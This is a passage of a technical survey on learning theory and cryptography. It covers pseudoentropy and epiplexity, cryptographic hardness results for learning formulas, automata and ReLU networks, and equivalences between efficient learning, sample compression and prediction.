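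As a result, the pseudoentropies of the individual bits can add up to far more than the pseudoentropy of the whole string. Take a million bits of generator output followed by the 128-bit seed that produced them. The whole string has at most 128 bits of pseudoentropy, because a test can run the generator on the last 128 bits and compare the result with the rest of the string. A compressor can store only the seed. But a predictor that reads from left to right reaches the seed last, so its total loss on the output is about a million bits. Its loss depends on the sum over individual bits, which Vadhan and Zheng call next-bit pseudoentropy.

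Unlike Shannon entropy, pseudoentropy can fall when more data is added to a sample. In this example, the output alone has a million bits of pseudoentropy, but the output and seed together have only 128.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Pseudoentropy measures how much of the data remains unpredictable, but not how much a model must contain to predict the rest. Finzi and colleagues proposed a pair of quantities that covers both. Let X be a random dataset of n bits, and consider every program P that can compute the probability of any n-bit string, and draw samples from the same distribution, within T(n) steps. Let P* be the program that minimizes

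|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The epiplexity of X, short for "epistemic complexity", is the length of P*. The time-bounded entropy is the average loss of P* on X. Both come from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest total description of model and data.

For n coin flips, P* is a short program that gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is a constant and the time-bounded entropy is n. If X is either 010101... or 101010..., with equal probability, both quantities are constants. A dataset has high epiplexity only if a long program lowers the loss by more bits than the program's own length. For the same reason, the time-bounded entropy can exceed the lowest loss of any efficient predictor, since P* leaves out a 2,000-bit addition that would lower the loss by only 1,000 bits.

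The earlier lower bound of n − 2 − nε(k) on the best model's loss is a lower bound on the time-bounded entropy of generator output. Finzi and colleagues also prove that the epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε(k). On coin flips, a model saves t bits or more with probability at most 2^(−t). Checking for such a saving is an efficient test, so on generator output the probability is at most 2^(−t) + ε(k). Summing these probabilities over t from 1 to n limits the average saving to roughly 1 + nε(k) bits. The coin-flip model's program length and loss total n bits plus a constant, so the length of the best program, which is the epiplexity, is at most a constant plus its average saving.

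G is a short program that draws samples quickly, but it isn't a candidate for P* because computing the probability of a given string would require finding the seeds that produce it.

An older measure called sophistication also separates structure from randomness, but for single strings and without a time limit. Finzi and colleagues show that simply adding a time limit makes it useless. A universal interpreter with a timeout can then serve as the model for every string, with everything specific to the string counted as data. Every string therefore has roughly the same small amount of structure.

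Natural data presumably have high epiplexity, but this is hard to prove for any particular distribution. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, some distributions have an epiplexity of at least order log n. Their proof uses a pseudorandom function F with a fixed m-bit key K. The data consist of a random m-bit input x followed by F_K(x), which is several times longer. With a model that contains the key, the total description length is about 2m bits, m for the key and m for x.

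A model that did nearly as well without being specific to K would distinguish F from a random function, so any one program can succeed for only a negligible fraction of keys. There are only about 2m programs of length log m or less, so for some key none of them succeeds, and P* for that key must be longer than log m.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic growth is very modest. The growth is logarithmic because the proof assumes only that the adversary's advantage is negligible, an assumption too weak to rule out more than polynomially many programs. If the advantage were exponentially small in m, the same counting argument would give a bound proportional to m. The proof also doesn't identify the key or show that anything other than stored keys can produce high epiplexity.

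### Estimates from loss curves

No one can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks. They encode the training process that produced the weights, because counting the bits in the weights themselves would greatly overstate the information in a large network trained on little data.

The simpler estimate uses prequential coding. The sender encodes each new batch of data with the current model and then trains the model on it. The receiver decodes the batch and trains an identical copy on it. By the end, the receiver has both the data and the final model, and the number of bits sent equals the area under the loss curve. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the same data with the final model leaves the area between the curve and its final level, which is the estimate of epiplexity. For example, if the loss falls steadily from 5 to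 3 bits per token over the first billion tokens and then stays there, the area is a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. The time-bounded entropy is the final loss per token times the number of tokens in the dataset.

A slower learner can reach the same final loss with a larger area, so the estimate depends on the training method. Finzi and colleagues therefore vary the network's size, the amount of training data and other settings to find the smallest total within a compute budget, which includes both training and evaluation. The estimate also grows with the dataset. If the loss falls towards its limit as (D₀/D)^β after D tokens, the area is

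β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β).

With β = 0.28, a value taken from published scaling laws, ten times as much data gives about five times the epiplexity when compute isn't a constraint.

Subtracting one estimated description length from the other is only a heuristic, because each estimate is an upper bound and the difference between two upper bounds need not bound the true difference. The subtraction also relies on symmetry of information, the rule that describing two objects together takes as many bits as describing one and then the other given the first. This rule holds for Kolmogorov complexity up to a small error, but Goldberg and colleagues note that it fails in general once programs have a time limit.

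Requential coding avoids both problems. A student network trains on synthetic tokens drawn from a series of teacher networks, usually copies of a model saved as it trained on the real data. The receiver has an identical copy of the student, so sending the teacher's tokens takes about as many bits as the divergence between teacher and student. Adding these divergences gives the length of an explicit program that rebuilds the student in a known time. Requential coding is typically two to ten times slower than prequential coding, but prequential estimates are usually several times larger. The two sets of estimates correlate well across the datasets that Finzi and colleagues tried, which include cellular automata, chess games, text and images.

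### When the seed is fixed

The definition and the estimates give different values for data from a generator with a fixed seed. In the earlier example of a million files that share a 128-bit seed, P* contains G and the seed if the seed is a known constant of the distribution. The time-bounded entropy is then zero, and the epiplexity is about the length of G plus 128 bits. But from the flat loss curve of a training run, one would estimate almost no epiplexity and a time-bounded entropy of a billion bits.

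The discrepancy arises because the definition limits how long P* may run, but not the time needed to find it. Finzi and colleagues criticize an earlier measure, V-entropy, for this same omission, and describe their own approach as limiting training and inference time together. Their estimates include training time, but the formal definition doesn't.

The result also depends on how we describe the distribution. If the seed is a random variable drawn once for the whole dataset, the theorem about generators applies to all billion bits together. The time-bounded entropy is then nearly a billion bits and the epiplexity is a constant, although the files and what a training run could learn from them haven't changed.

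Finzi and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could restrict the candidates to models that a given architecture and optimization procedure can reach. This would make the definition agree with the loss curve, since no feasible procedure reaches the model that contains the seed. But epiplexity would then depend on the training procedure as well as the data, and a better procedure could find structure where the old one found none.

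## Learning problems made hard by cryptography

Valiant (1984) introduced PAC learning in *A Theory of the Learnable*, when pseudorandom functions were still new. He noted that these functions form a class of rules that a learner with unlimited time can learn from a modest number of examples, but that no efficient learner can learn at all. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, traces four decades of hardness results to this remark.

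### Turning a learner into a test

The proof shows that any efficient learner for a pseudorandom function would also be a way to break it. Take a pseudorandom function with 128-bit inputs, and suppose that, in nine runs out of ten, some learner produces a rule that is right on at least 90% of inputs. A tester has access to an unknown function f, which is either the pseudorandom function with a random key or a table of coin flips. The tester does the following:

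1. Run the learner. Whenever it needs an example, pick a random input x, look up f(x) and supply the pair.
2. Try the learner's rule on 1,000 new random inputs.
3. Answer "pseudorandom" if the rule is right at least 750 times, and "random" otherwise.

If f is pseudorandom, the tester gives the right answer about nine times in ten. If f is a table of coin flips, the labels of new inputs are independent of everything the learner received, so the learner's rule is right about 500 times, and the chance that it is right at least 750 times is below 10^(−50). The tester's advantage is therefore about 0.9, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out.

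The same argument covers weaker learners, such as one whose rule is right only 51% of the time. Testing that rule would take a few hundred thousand inputs, which is still feasible. The argument also covers learners that choose their own inputs, because the tester can look up any entry of f.

### Enough examples, too little time

As with the 128-bit seed earlier, lack of information isn't the problem. A similar count works for any class of 2^k rules. Suppose a learner with unlimited time outputs any rule in the class that agrees with all m of its examples. A rule with error above ε agrees with all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any such rule survives is therefore at most 2^k × e^(−εm), and this is below δ once

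m ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

This bound is useful even for very large classes. Specifying a circuit of 10,000 two-input gates takes about 300,000 bits, so with both tolerances at 1%, roughly 21 million examples are enough to learn any such circuit. But the obvious method has to search through about 2^300,000 circuits.

If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could do this search. Servedio points out that hardness results for such classes must therefore assume at least that P differs from NP. The results that apply to neural networks assume more, because they rely on problems that are hard on typical inputs.

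### The form of the answer

Some hardness results apply only if the learner must state its rule in a particular form. A DNF formula is an OR of ANDs, called its terms, such as (x1 AND x3) OR (x2 AND NOT x4). Learning three-term DNF formulas, for example, is hard if the learner must output a three-term DNF formula.

The proof turns a graph into a set of examples. Each node i becomes a positive example with a 0 at position i and 1s everywhere else, and each edge becomes a negative example with 0s at the positions of its two ends. Some three-term formula fits all these examples exactly when the nodes can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. Given such a colouring, the term for red is the AND of the variables of all nodes that aren't red, and the other two terms are built the same way. A learner that always found a three-term formula could therefore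 decide whether a graph has such a colouring, which is an NP-complete problem.

However, the problem becomes easy if the learner can output a different kind of formula. Multiplying out a three-term formula gives an AND of ORs, each with at most three variables or negated variables. For n variables, there are only on the order of n³ such ORs. The learner can start with all of them, cross out any that is false on a positive example, and output the AND of the rest.

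A neural network trained on examples from a DNF formula doesn't have to express what it learns as a DNF formula, so hardness results that restrict the form of the learner's answer don't apply to it. The rest of this section covers results that allow any rule an efficient program can evaluate, including every neural network small enough to run.

### Decryption as a learning problem

Pseudorandom functions show that polynomial-size circuits are hard to learn, but these circuits can compute anything an efficient program can. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant looked for simpler rules that are still hard to learn and found examples in public-key encryption.

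In a public-key encryption system, Alice publishes a program f that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and she keeps a secret that lets her decrypt. An eavesdropper, Eve, can pick a message x and compute y = f(x), which gives her a labelled example (y, x) of the decryption function. She can make as many of these examples as she likes. If an efficient learner could find an accurate rule from them, Eve could read messages sent to Alice. So if the encryption is secure, the decryption function is hard to learn, even though Alice computes it with a small circuit.

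RSA encryption with exponent 3 maps x to x³ mod N, where N is the product of two secret primes. With the toy primes 5 and 11, N is 55 and the message 7 becomes 13. To decrypt, the recipient raises 13 to the power 27 mod 55 and gets 7 back. The decryption exponent, here 27, is easy to compute from the two primes, but nobody knows how to find it efficiently from N alone when the primes are large.

Computing a large power takes a long sequence of steps, so this decryption rule isn't yet very simple. Kearns and Valiant simplified it by replacing the input y with the list y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, all mod N. For y = 13, the list is 13, 4, 16, 36, 31. The secret exponent 27 is 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, and it determines which numbers to multiply. Decryption only has to multiply 13, 4, 36 and 31, which gives 7 mod 55. The longer input doesn't help an efficient learner, because it could already compute the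 list from y.

A circuit whose depth grows only as log n can do this multiplication, and any such circuit is equivalent to a Boolean formula of polynomial size. So if inverting RSA is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the output of Boolean formulas even slightly better than guessing. Kearns and Valiant proved the same for finite automata, which read their input once while moving between a limited number of states, and for threshold circuits of constant depth, which they describe as simplified neural networks.

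The proof uses very unusual inputs, each a list of repeated squares. It rules out PAC learning, which requires success on every input distribution, but formulas might still be learnable on uniformly random inputs. The argument also fails for a learner that chooses its own inputs, because answering its queries might require decrypting a y that Eve didn't produce herself.

### Uniformly random inputs

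Kharitonov's *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* removes both limitations. It shows that on uniformly random inputs, even weak learning, which only requires a rule slightly better than guessing, is as hard for formulas or constant-depth threshold circuits as factoring Blum integers. These are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The result holds even if the learner can look up the label of any input it chooses, and it extends to every input distribution except those on which learning is trivial. Kharitonov's *Cryptographic Lower Bounds for Learnability of Boolean Functions on the Uniform Distribution* derives hardness for circuits of logarithmic depth from the subset sum problem rather than factoring.

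Random inputs make some classes easier to learn. Linial, Mansour and Nisan found an algorithm that learns constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates on uniform inputs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning n raised to a power of log n. Servedio reports that Kharitonov showed that this running time is close to the best possible, under a stronger assumption about factoring.

A large quantum computer could factor efficiently, so hardness proofs that rely on factoring do not apply to quantum learners. *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits*, by Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram, instead relies on cryptosystems designed to resist quantum attacks. It shows that, if those cryptosystems are secure, constant-depth circuits are hard to learn on uniform inputs even for quantum learners.

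### Small formulas from random constraints

These methods left open whether DNF formulas are learnable when the learner's answer can take any form. *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) used random K-SAT formulas to give evidence that they aren't. A K-SAT formula is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of K variables or negated variables. When K is 3, a given assignment of values satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. With more than about 5.2 clauses per variable, a random formula therefore almost certainly has no satisfying assignment.

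A refutation algorithm must recognise this for nearly all random formulas without ever calling a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The task gets easier with more clauses, and the best known efficient algorithms need roughly n^(K/2) clauses for n variables. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz assumed that the required power of n grows without limit as K increases.

To connect this to learning, the proof converts the formula into a sample that contains both labels. If each clause were instead an input labeled with its truth value under a hidden satisfying assignment, every label would be 1, and a rule that always answers 1 would fit. A small DNF formula fits the sample if the original formula was satisfiable, but if the original was random, any fixed rule almost certainly fits badly.

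A counting argument shows that the learner must then fail. Once its internal coin tosses are fixed, a learner that reads m examples with n-bit inputs can output at most 2^(m(n+1)) rules. If M labels are coin flips, each of these rules has an error of 1/4 or less on them with probability at most 2^(−M/8). So when M is much larger than 8m(n + 1), almost certainly none of the rules fits that well, and a good fit shows that the K-SAT formula was satisfiable.

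It follows that no efficient algorithm can learn DNF formulas whose number of terms grows faster than log n, and that such an algorithm can do essentially no better than guess at random. The same holds for intersections of that many halfspaces, where a halfspace is a rule that checks whether a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold.

The K-SAT assumption deserves some caution because a related one has failed. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz had earlier used a broader assumption about random constraint problems, which Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer soon refuted with an efficient algorithm. The K-SAT assumption is weaker, and it concerns a problem researchers have studied for decades.

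### Smaller formulas from local generators

Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, needed even fewer terms. They used a generator proposed by Goldreich, which computes each output bit by applying a fixed function P to the seed bits at k randomly chosen positions. The seed is secret, but the positions are public. Daniely and Vardi assumed that for every power s, there is some constant k and some P for which the generator stretches n bits to n^s bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits with an advantage above 1/3.

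This gives a learning problem in which the input is a list of k positions, the label is the corresponding output bit, and the hidden rule contains the seed. The rule can be written as a DNF formula if each position is encoded as a block of n bits that are all 1s except for a 0 at that position. The seed bit there is 1 exactly when the AND of the block's bits at all positions where the seed has a 0 is 1. If the seed is 1011, for instance, this check uses only the second bit of the block. Each term combines k such checks to match one pattern of seed bits. The formula needs a term for each pattern on which P outputs 1, so it has at most 2^k terms.

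To handle a learner that uses more examples, the proof needs a generator with more output, which may need a larger k. The proof therefore rules out learning when the number of terms grows with n, however slowly, but not when it is fixed. This result can't be improved much, because Valiant had already shown how to learn formulas with any fixed number of terms.

Under the same assumption, Daniely and Vardi showed that finite automata are hard to learn even weakly on uniformly random inputs, a question that had been open for over 30 years.

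### Neural networks with Gaussian inputs

Daniely and Vardi also extended their results to ReLU networks. Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They assumed that the network's inputs were drawn independently from a normal distribution.

Their method converts an example with a binary input x into one with a Gaussian input z. Draw a normally distributed number for each bit, and make it positive if the bit is 1 and negative if it is 0. If x was uniformly random, then z has exactly the normal distribution. The network now has to recover the bits from the signs. But its output varies continuously, so it makes errors when a number is close to zero. Daniely and Vardi therefore subtract a penalty that is large in those cases and use the label

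ReLU(f(x) − penalty(z)).

When the penalty is large, the label is 0 and the error doesn't matter. Anyone with the original example can compute this label without knowing f, and a network with a few extra layers can compute it from z. A learner for such networks would therefore break the generator. The result applies to networks with three layers of ReLU units.

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, removed one layer by starting from the Learning with Rounding problem. Each example consists of a random vector and its inner product with a secret vector, reduced mod q and then rounded to a coarser scale. For example, if q is 16, the secret is (3, 5) and the random vector is (2, 7), the inner product is 41, which is 9 mod 16. On a scale of four levels numbered 0 to 3, this rounds down to 2. Without the rounding, one could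 find the secret by solving linear equations.

Before the reduction mod q, the inner product can take only polynomially many values. A network can handle each value separately and deal with the sign errors in the same layer, so two hidden layers are enough. Chen and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time learner for these networks would solve Learning with Rounding in quasi-polynomial time. The labels contain no noise, so the difficulty comes entirely from the network that produced them. But the theorem applies only to learners that reach a squared error of 1/poly(d), where d is the number of inputs.

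They also showed that deeper networks of some constant depth are hard to learn even if the learner can query the network on any input. Networks with one hidden layer can be learned efficiently with queries, but whether they can be learned efficiently from random Gaussian examples alone is still open in general.

The table lists the main results. "Some distribution" means that the proof rules out a learner that works for every input distribution.

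| Result | Assumption | Target class | Inputs | What no efficient learner can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant | one-way functions exist | polynomial-size circuits | uniform, or chosen by the learner | beat guessing noticeably |
| Kearns and Valiant | inverting RSA, factoring Blum integers or recognising squares mod N is hard | Boolean formulas, finite automata, constant-depth threshold circuits | some distribution | beat guessing noticeably |
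| Kharitonov | factoring Blum integers is hard | Boolean formulas, constant-depth threshold circuits | uniform, or chosen by the learner | beat guessing noticeably |
| Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz | refuting random K-SAT formulas is hard | DNF formulas with more than about log n terms | some distribution | beat guessing noticeably |
| Daniely and Vardi | local generators with any polynomial stretch exist | DNF formulas with any growing number of terms | some distribution | beat guessing noticeably |
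| Daniely and Vardi | the same | finite automata | uniform | beat guessing noticeably |
| Daniely and Vardi | the same | networks with three layers of ReLU units | Gaussian | reach any desired squared error |
| Chen and colleagues | Learning with Rounding has no quasi-polynomial-time algorithm | ReLU networks with two hidden layers | Gaussian | reach squared error 1/poly(d) |

### Easy members of hard classes

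PAC learning requires success on every rule in a class, so a class can be hard to learn even if many of its rules are easy. The class of DNF formulas includes "x1 AND x2", which a learner can find from a handful of examples. No single rule is hard on its own, because a learner could ignore its examples and always output that rule. Hardness requires a family of rules, such as the pseudorandom functions with all possible keys, and a learner that doesn't know which of them it has to learn.

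*Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs* (Karchmer, 2023) gives an example of a class that is hard or easy to learn depending on the distribution from which the rules are drawn. Each rule is a majority vote over halfspaces. Klivans and Sherstov had built such rules from an encryption scheme based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). If certain lattice problems are hard, every efficient learner fails on rules drawn from Klivans and Sherstov's distribution.

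Karchmer proved that rules drawn in another way are easy to learn. Each rule is the majority vote of a random subset of a fixed list of polynomially many halfspaces. For any such list, an efficient algorithm can learn most of these rules on any input distribution, even without knowing the list or how likely each subset is. Karchmer calls these distributions over rules more natural because no cryptographer designed them, but they are still quite restrictive, since all the rules have to share one list.

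## When efficient learning and compression are the same task

A pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key produces labels that have a very short description, yet no efficient learner can predict them. No efficient algorithm can find that description either, because an algorithm that found it, or even a much longer description, could predict new labels. In several settings, an efficient compressor can be converted into an efficient learner, and an efficient learner into a compressor. The learner in these conversions only has to predict well, and may not find the process that generated the data.

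### Short rules that fit the examples

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved in 1987 that a learner predicts well if it outputs a rule that fits all its examples and is much shorter than the list of their labels. Such a learner is called an Occam algorithm, after Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simple explanations.

The proof is the earlier count for a class of 2^k rules, except that the true rule no longer has to belong to the class. Suppose the learner's rule always has ℓ bits in some fixed language, and call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. As before, the chance that any bad rule fits all m examples is at most 2^ℓ × e^(−εm), which is below δ once

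m ≥ (ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

For a 1,000-bit rule, 5% error and 99% confidence, the bound is (693.1 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 14,000 examples. There are about 10^301 rules of that length, and each one with more than 5% error has a probability of at most about 10^(−303) of fitting all 14,000 examples.

The only fact about simplicity that the proof uses is that there are few short rules. The rules can be written in any language, provided the learner chooses it before seeing the examples. Otherwise the learner could invent a language in which a rule that merely memorises the sample is one bit long.

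Halfspaces have an efficient Occam algorithm. Goldberg and colleagues explain that linear programming finds weights that fit any sample labelled by a halfspace, and that n binary inputs allow only about 2^(n²) different halfspaces. With 100 inputs, 10,000 bits are enough to identify a halfspace, so about 139,000 examples give 5% error with 99% confidence. The same method covers more complicated rules if the learner adds products of inputs, such as x1x2x5, as extra inputs. But there are roughly n^d products of up to d inputs, and DNF formulas require a d that grows with n.

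Blumer and colleagues also allowed the rule to grow with the sample, as long as it grows more slowly. Suppose the rule has at most A × m^β bits, where β is below 1 and A is polynomial in the input length and the size of the true rule. The term εm in the exponent eventually exceeds the length of the rule, so a polynomial number of examples is still enough, but that number can be very large. With A = 1,000 and β = 1/2, the same 5% error needs about 192 million examples instead of 14,000.

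A rule that compresses the labels even slightly predicts better than guessing. Suppose a rule is 1% shorter than the list of a million labels that it fits. There are 2^990,000 rules of that length, and each one that is right on at most 50.3% of inputs fits all the labels with probability at most 0.503^1,000,000. The chance that any such rule fits them all is therefore below 2^(−1,000), so the rule that was found is almost certainly right on more than 50.3% of new inputs. An efficient algorithm that shortened the labels of a pseudorandom function by even 1% would therefore break the function.

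This argument requires the rule to run quickly. Otherwise, a learner could store 150 examples and output the rule "find a key that fits these examples, then use it to label the new input". With 128-bit inputs, this rule is only about 20,000 bits long and takes almost no time to write down, but evaluating it would take up to 2^128 steps. To exclude such rules, Servedio defines a learner as running in time t only if its rule can also be evaluated in time t.

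Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990. Given m examples, treat them as the entire distribution and run a PAC learner on it with tolerance ε. The resulting rule is wrong on at most εm of the examples, and adding a list of these exceptions makes it fit them all. If the learner's rule has at most A/ε^k bits and each input has n bits, the total length is about

A/ε^k + nεm.

Choosing ε = m^(−1/(k+1)) makes both terms proportional to m^(k/(k+1)), which grows more slowly than m. This turns the PAC learner into an Occam algorithm. The converse is partial because the learner must be allowed to output a rule with a list of exceptions. This is not a problem if the learner may output any fast program, but a halfspace with a list of exceptions is usually no longer a halfspace.

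### Keeping a few of the examples

Counting bits doesn't help when a rule contains real numbers, which may need infinitely many digits. In 1986, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced another kind of compression, in which the learner keeps a few labelled examples and rebuilds a rule from them. The rebuilt rule must correctly label every example in the original sample, including those the learner discarded.

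Suppose the true rule labels a number 1 if it lies in some unknown interval, and 0 otherwise. The learner keeps the smallest and largest numbers labeled 1 and rebuilds the rule as the interval between them. This interval contains every example labeled 1, and it contains no example labeled 0 because it is part of the true interval. If no examples are labeled 1, the rebuilt rule labels every number 0. Two examples are enough to recover the labels of a sample of any size, and a rectangle in the plane needs four.

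The Occam proof doesn't apply directly, because the rebuilt rule depends on the sample. Littlestone and Warmuth first fix which positions in the sample the learner keeps. Once those examples are known, the rule is fixed, and the others are independent of it. A bad rule fits the remaining m − i examples with probability at most e^(−ε(m−i)), where i is the number kept. Adding up over all choices of at most k positions gives

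Pr[error > ε] ≤ Σ C(m, i) e^(−ε(m−i)), with i running from 0 to k,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of m. If the learner also stores b bits of extra information, the bound is 2^b times larger. For intervals, 310 examples give 5% error with 99% confidence.

Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether every learnable class has such a scheme. When computation is unlimited, a class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, since no interval can contain the outer two of three numbers but not the middle one.

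Moran and Yehudayoff (2015) proved in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* that every class of VC dimension d has a compression scheme whose size is at most exponential in d, however large the sample. Their proof uses a min-max argument like the one for computational entropy. For any weighting of the sample, some small subset of the examples yields a rule that is correct on at least two thirds of the weight. By the min-max theorem, there is a mixture of these rules whose majority vote is correct on every example. A limited number of rules drawn from the mixture gives the same majority vote, so the scheme only needs to keep the examples that produced those rules. The number of rules needed can be exponential in d.

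Nobody knows whether a constant times d examples would be enough. Warmuth offered $600 for a proof, as Pálvölgyi and Tardos recount in *Unlabeled Compression Schemes Exceeding the VC-dimension*. They found a class of VC dimension 2 for which two examples aren't enough if the learner must discard the labels.

### Efficient sample compression

A pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key has a sample compression scheme that keeps at most 128 examples. The scheme starts with all 2^128 keys and predicts each label by their majority vote. Whenever the vote is wrong on an example, the scheme keeps that example and discards every key that disagrees with it. This removes at least half of the remaining keys and never the true one, so after at most 128 steps the vote is right on the whole sample. Anyone with unlimited time can then rebuild a million labels from the kept examples by repeating the vote.

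This class has no efficient compression scheme, since Littlestone and Warmuth's bound would turn one into an efficient learner. Their theorem gives an efficient learner only if choosing the examples, rebuilding the rule from them and evaluating it are all fast. Otherwise, it shows only that a certain number of examples contains enough information to learn the rule.

An efficient learner gives an efficient compression scheme if the number of kept examples may grow slowly with the sample size. The method is boosting, which Schapire and Freund developed around 1990. It trains the learner on a small subset until the learner's rule is right on at least two thirds of the sample. It then gives more weight to the examples the rule got wrong, draws a new subset according to the weights, and repeats. After about 18 ln m rounds, the majority vote of the rules is right on all m examples, and the scheme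 keeps the subsets that produced the rules.

If each subset has 500 examples, a sample of a million needs about 250 rounds and 125,000 kept examples, while a sample of a billion needs only about 370 rounds and 187,000. For yes-or-no labels, efficient learning and efficient sample compression are therefore equivalent up to this logarithmic growth. *On statistical learning via the lens of compression* (David, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2016) proves that learnability is also equivalent to compression to logarithmic size when there are many possible labels, though it places no limit on computation.

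### From predictors to compressors and back

For data without labels, such as text, an efficient next-bit predictor gives an efficient compressor through arithmetic coding. The encoder and decoder both run the predictor and must get exactly the same probabilities. Inaccurate probabilities only make the code longer, but a tiny difference between the encoder's and decoder's probabilities can make decoding fail. Such differences can arise when the predictor estimates probabilities by random sampling. Goldberg and colleagues describe a solution in which the encoder and decoder add the same small random shift to each estimate and round the result to a coarse grid. Independent estimates then almost always round to the same value, and the shift is the only extra information the encoder has to send. With an accurate predictor, the average code length for n bits is within a constant times log n of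 the entropy.

To go back from a compressor to a predictor, let c(x) be the number of bits the compressor uses for a file x, and define

q(x) = 2^(−c(x))/Z, where Z is the sum of 2^(−c(y)) over all possible files y.

Substituting q into the formula for the divergence gives

KL(p‖q) = (average code length − H(p)) + log Z.

If no codeword is the beginning of another, Z is at most 1, so log Z is at most 0. A compressor that wastes an average of 3 bits per file therefore gives a distribution with a divergence of at most 3 bits per file.

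A compressor can be used to predict the next symbol by appending each possible symbol to the text so far, compressing the result, and measuring how much longer the code becomes. If appending "a" adds 1 bit and appending "b" adds 3 bits, their weights are 1/2 and 1/8, which normalize to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. *Language Modeling Is Compression* used gzip to generate data this way. However, Goldberg and colleagues caution that a good overall compression rate doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for each symbol.

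The earlier file, a million bits of generator output followed by the 128-bit seed, shows why. An efficient compressor stores only the seed, and q is then very close to the true distribution of complete files. Getting the probability of the next bit from q requires summing q over every possible completion of the file, and there are far too many. No shortcut can exist, because computing these probabilities efficiently would break the generator. Compressing only the beginning of the file doesn't help either, because the seed comes at the end.

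A predictor needs a code that is short at every stage. Goldberg and colleagues describe a theorem by Hirahara and Nanashima that makes this precise for efficiently sampled data. In the theorem, a file is split into short blocks, and each is described by a fast program that can read all earlier blocks. An efficient predictor of the next symbol exists if and only if the average total length of these descriptions is close to the entropy, allowing for the length of the sampling program and about log n extra bits per block.

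The predictor in the proof runs randomly chosen programs that can read the earlier blocks. It discards any whose output disagrees with the part of the current block already seen, and takes the next symbol from a program that remains. A block has only a constant times log n bits, so a polynomial number of attempts is enough to match it. But more accurate predictions need longer blocks, and the number of attempts grows roughly as n^(1/ε) for error ε, which is 10^30 when n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1.

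The theorem applies to one source at a time, so it doesn't need to assume that one-way functions don't exist. A method that had to predict every efficiently sampled source would need that assumption. But the theorem doesn't identify which natural sources meet its condition.

Ordinary compressors can miss short descriptions for reasons unrelated to cryptography. The LZ78 algorithm approaches the best possible compression rate on any source with stable statistics, without knowing the source. Yet Goldberg and colleagues note that it fails to compress the binary numbers 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, written one after another, even though a very short, fast program prints them.

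### Learning from a test of compressibility

An algorithm might recognise that a string has a short description without being able to find one. Recognising short descriptions can be enough for learning, though it seems much less useful than finding them.

If a circuit with an s-bit description labels m random inputs, the labels add at most about s bits to the description of the inputs. If the labels are coin flips, they add about m bits. If an efficient test can distinguish these two kinds of labeled list when m is much larger than s, Yao's hybrid argument converts the test into a predictor that guesses some label i from the inputs and the earlier labels. To label a new input, the learner puts it at position i in a list of known examples and runs the predictor. The guesses are only slightly better than chance, but boosting can improve them if the test works for every distribution of inputs.

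For many classes of circuits, nobody has such a test for lists of random examples. Carmosino, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova showed in 2016 how to instead use a test that reads the complete table of a function's values. The test must reject the table of every function with a small circuit and accept at least half of all tables. Razborov and Rudich had found that many proofs about the limits of small circuits contain such a test, which they called a natural property.

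The learner can't write out the full table of the unknown function f, because a table for 100-bit inputs has 2^100 entries. Instead, it uses f to build a shorter string with the Nisan–Wigderson generator. If f takes n-bit inputs, the generator takes a random string z and m sets of n positions in z. Bit j of the output is f applied to the bits of z at the positions in set j. Any two sets share at most log m positions.

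If f has a small circuit, so does the function that maps j to bit j of the output. The output is therefore the table of a simple function, and for suitable m the test distinguishes it from coin flips. The hybrid argument then gives a predictor that guesses some bit i from the bits before it. The learner uses this predictor to label inputs of f:

1. Fix random values for all bits of z outside set i. The bits in set i are left for the input x.
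2. For each earlier set j, look up f on every input that could result as x varies, and store the answers in a table. Sets i and j have at most log m positions in common, so each table has at most m entries.
3. To label x, write it into set i, read the earlier output bits from the tables, and run the predictor.

For an output of 1,024 bits, the tables need at most about a million values of f. The predictor is again only slightly better than chance, so Carmosino and colleagues apply the method to a harder function built from f. Predicting that function slightly better than chance is enough to construct an accurate rule for f.

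They used this to learn constant-depth circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates and gates that count modulo a fixed prime. Razborov and Smolensky had proved in the 1980s that certain functions need very large circuits of this type, and the test comes from their proofs. The learner runs in quasi-polynomial time on uniformly random inputs and needs to look up f on inputs of its choice. According to Goldberg and colleagues, no other known technique learns these circuits, and it is an open problem whether random examples alone are enough, even in subexponential time.

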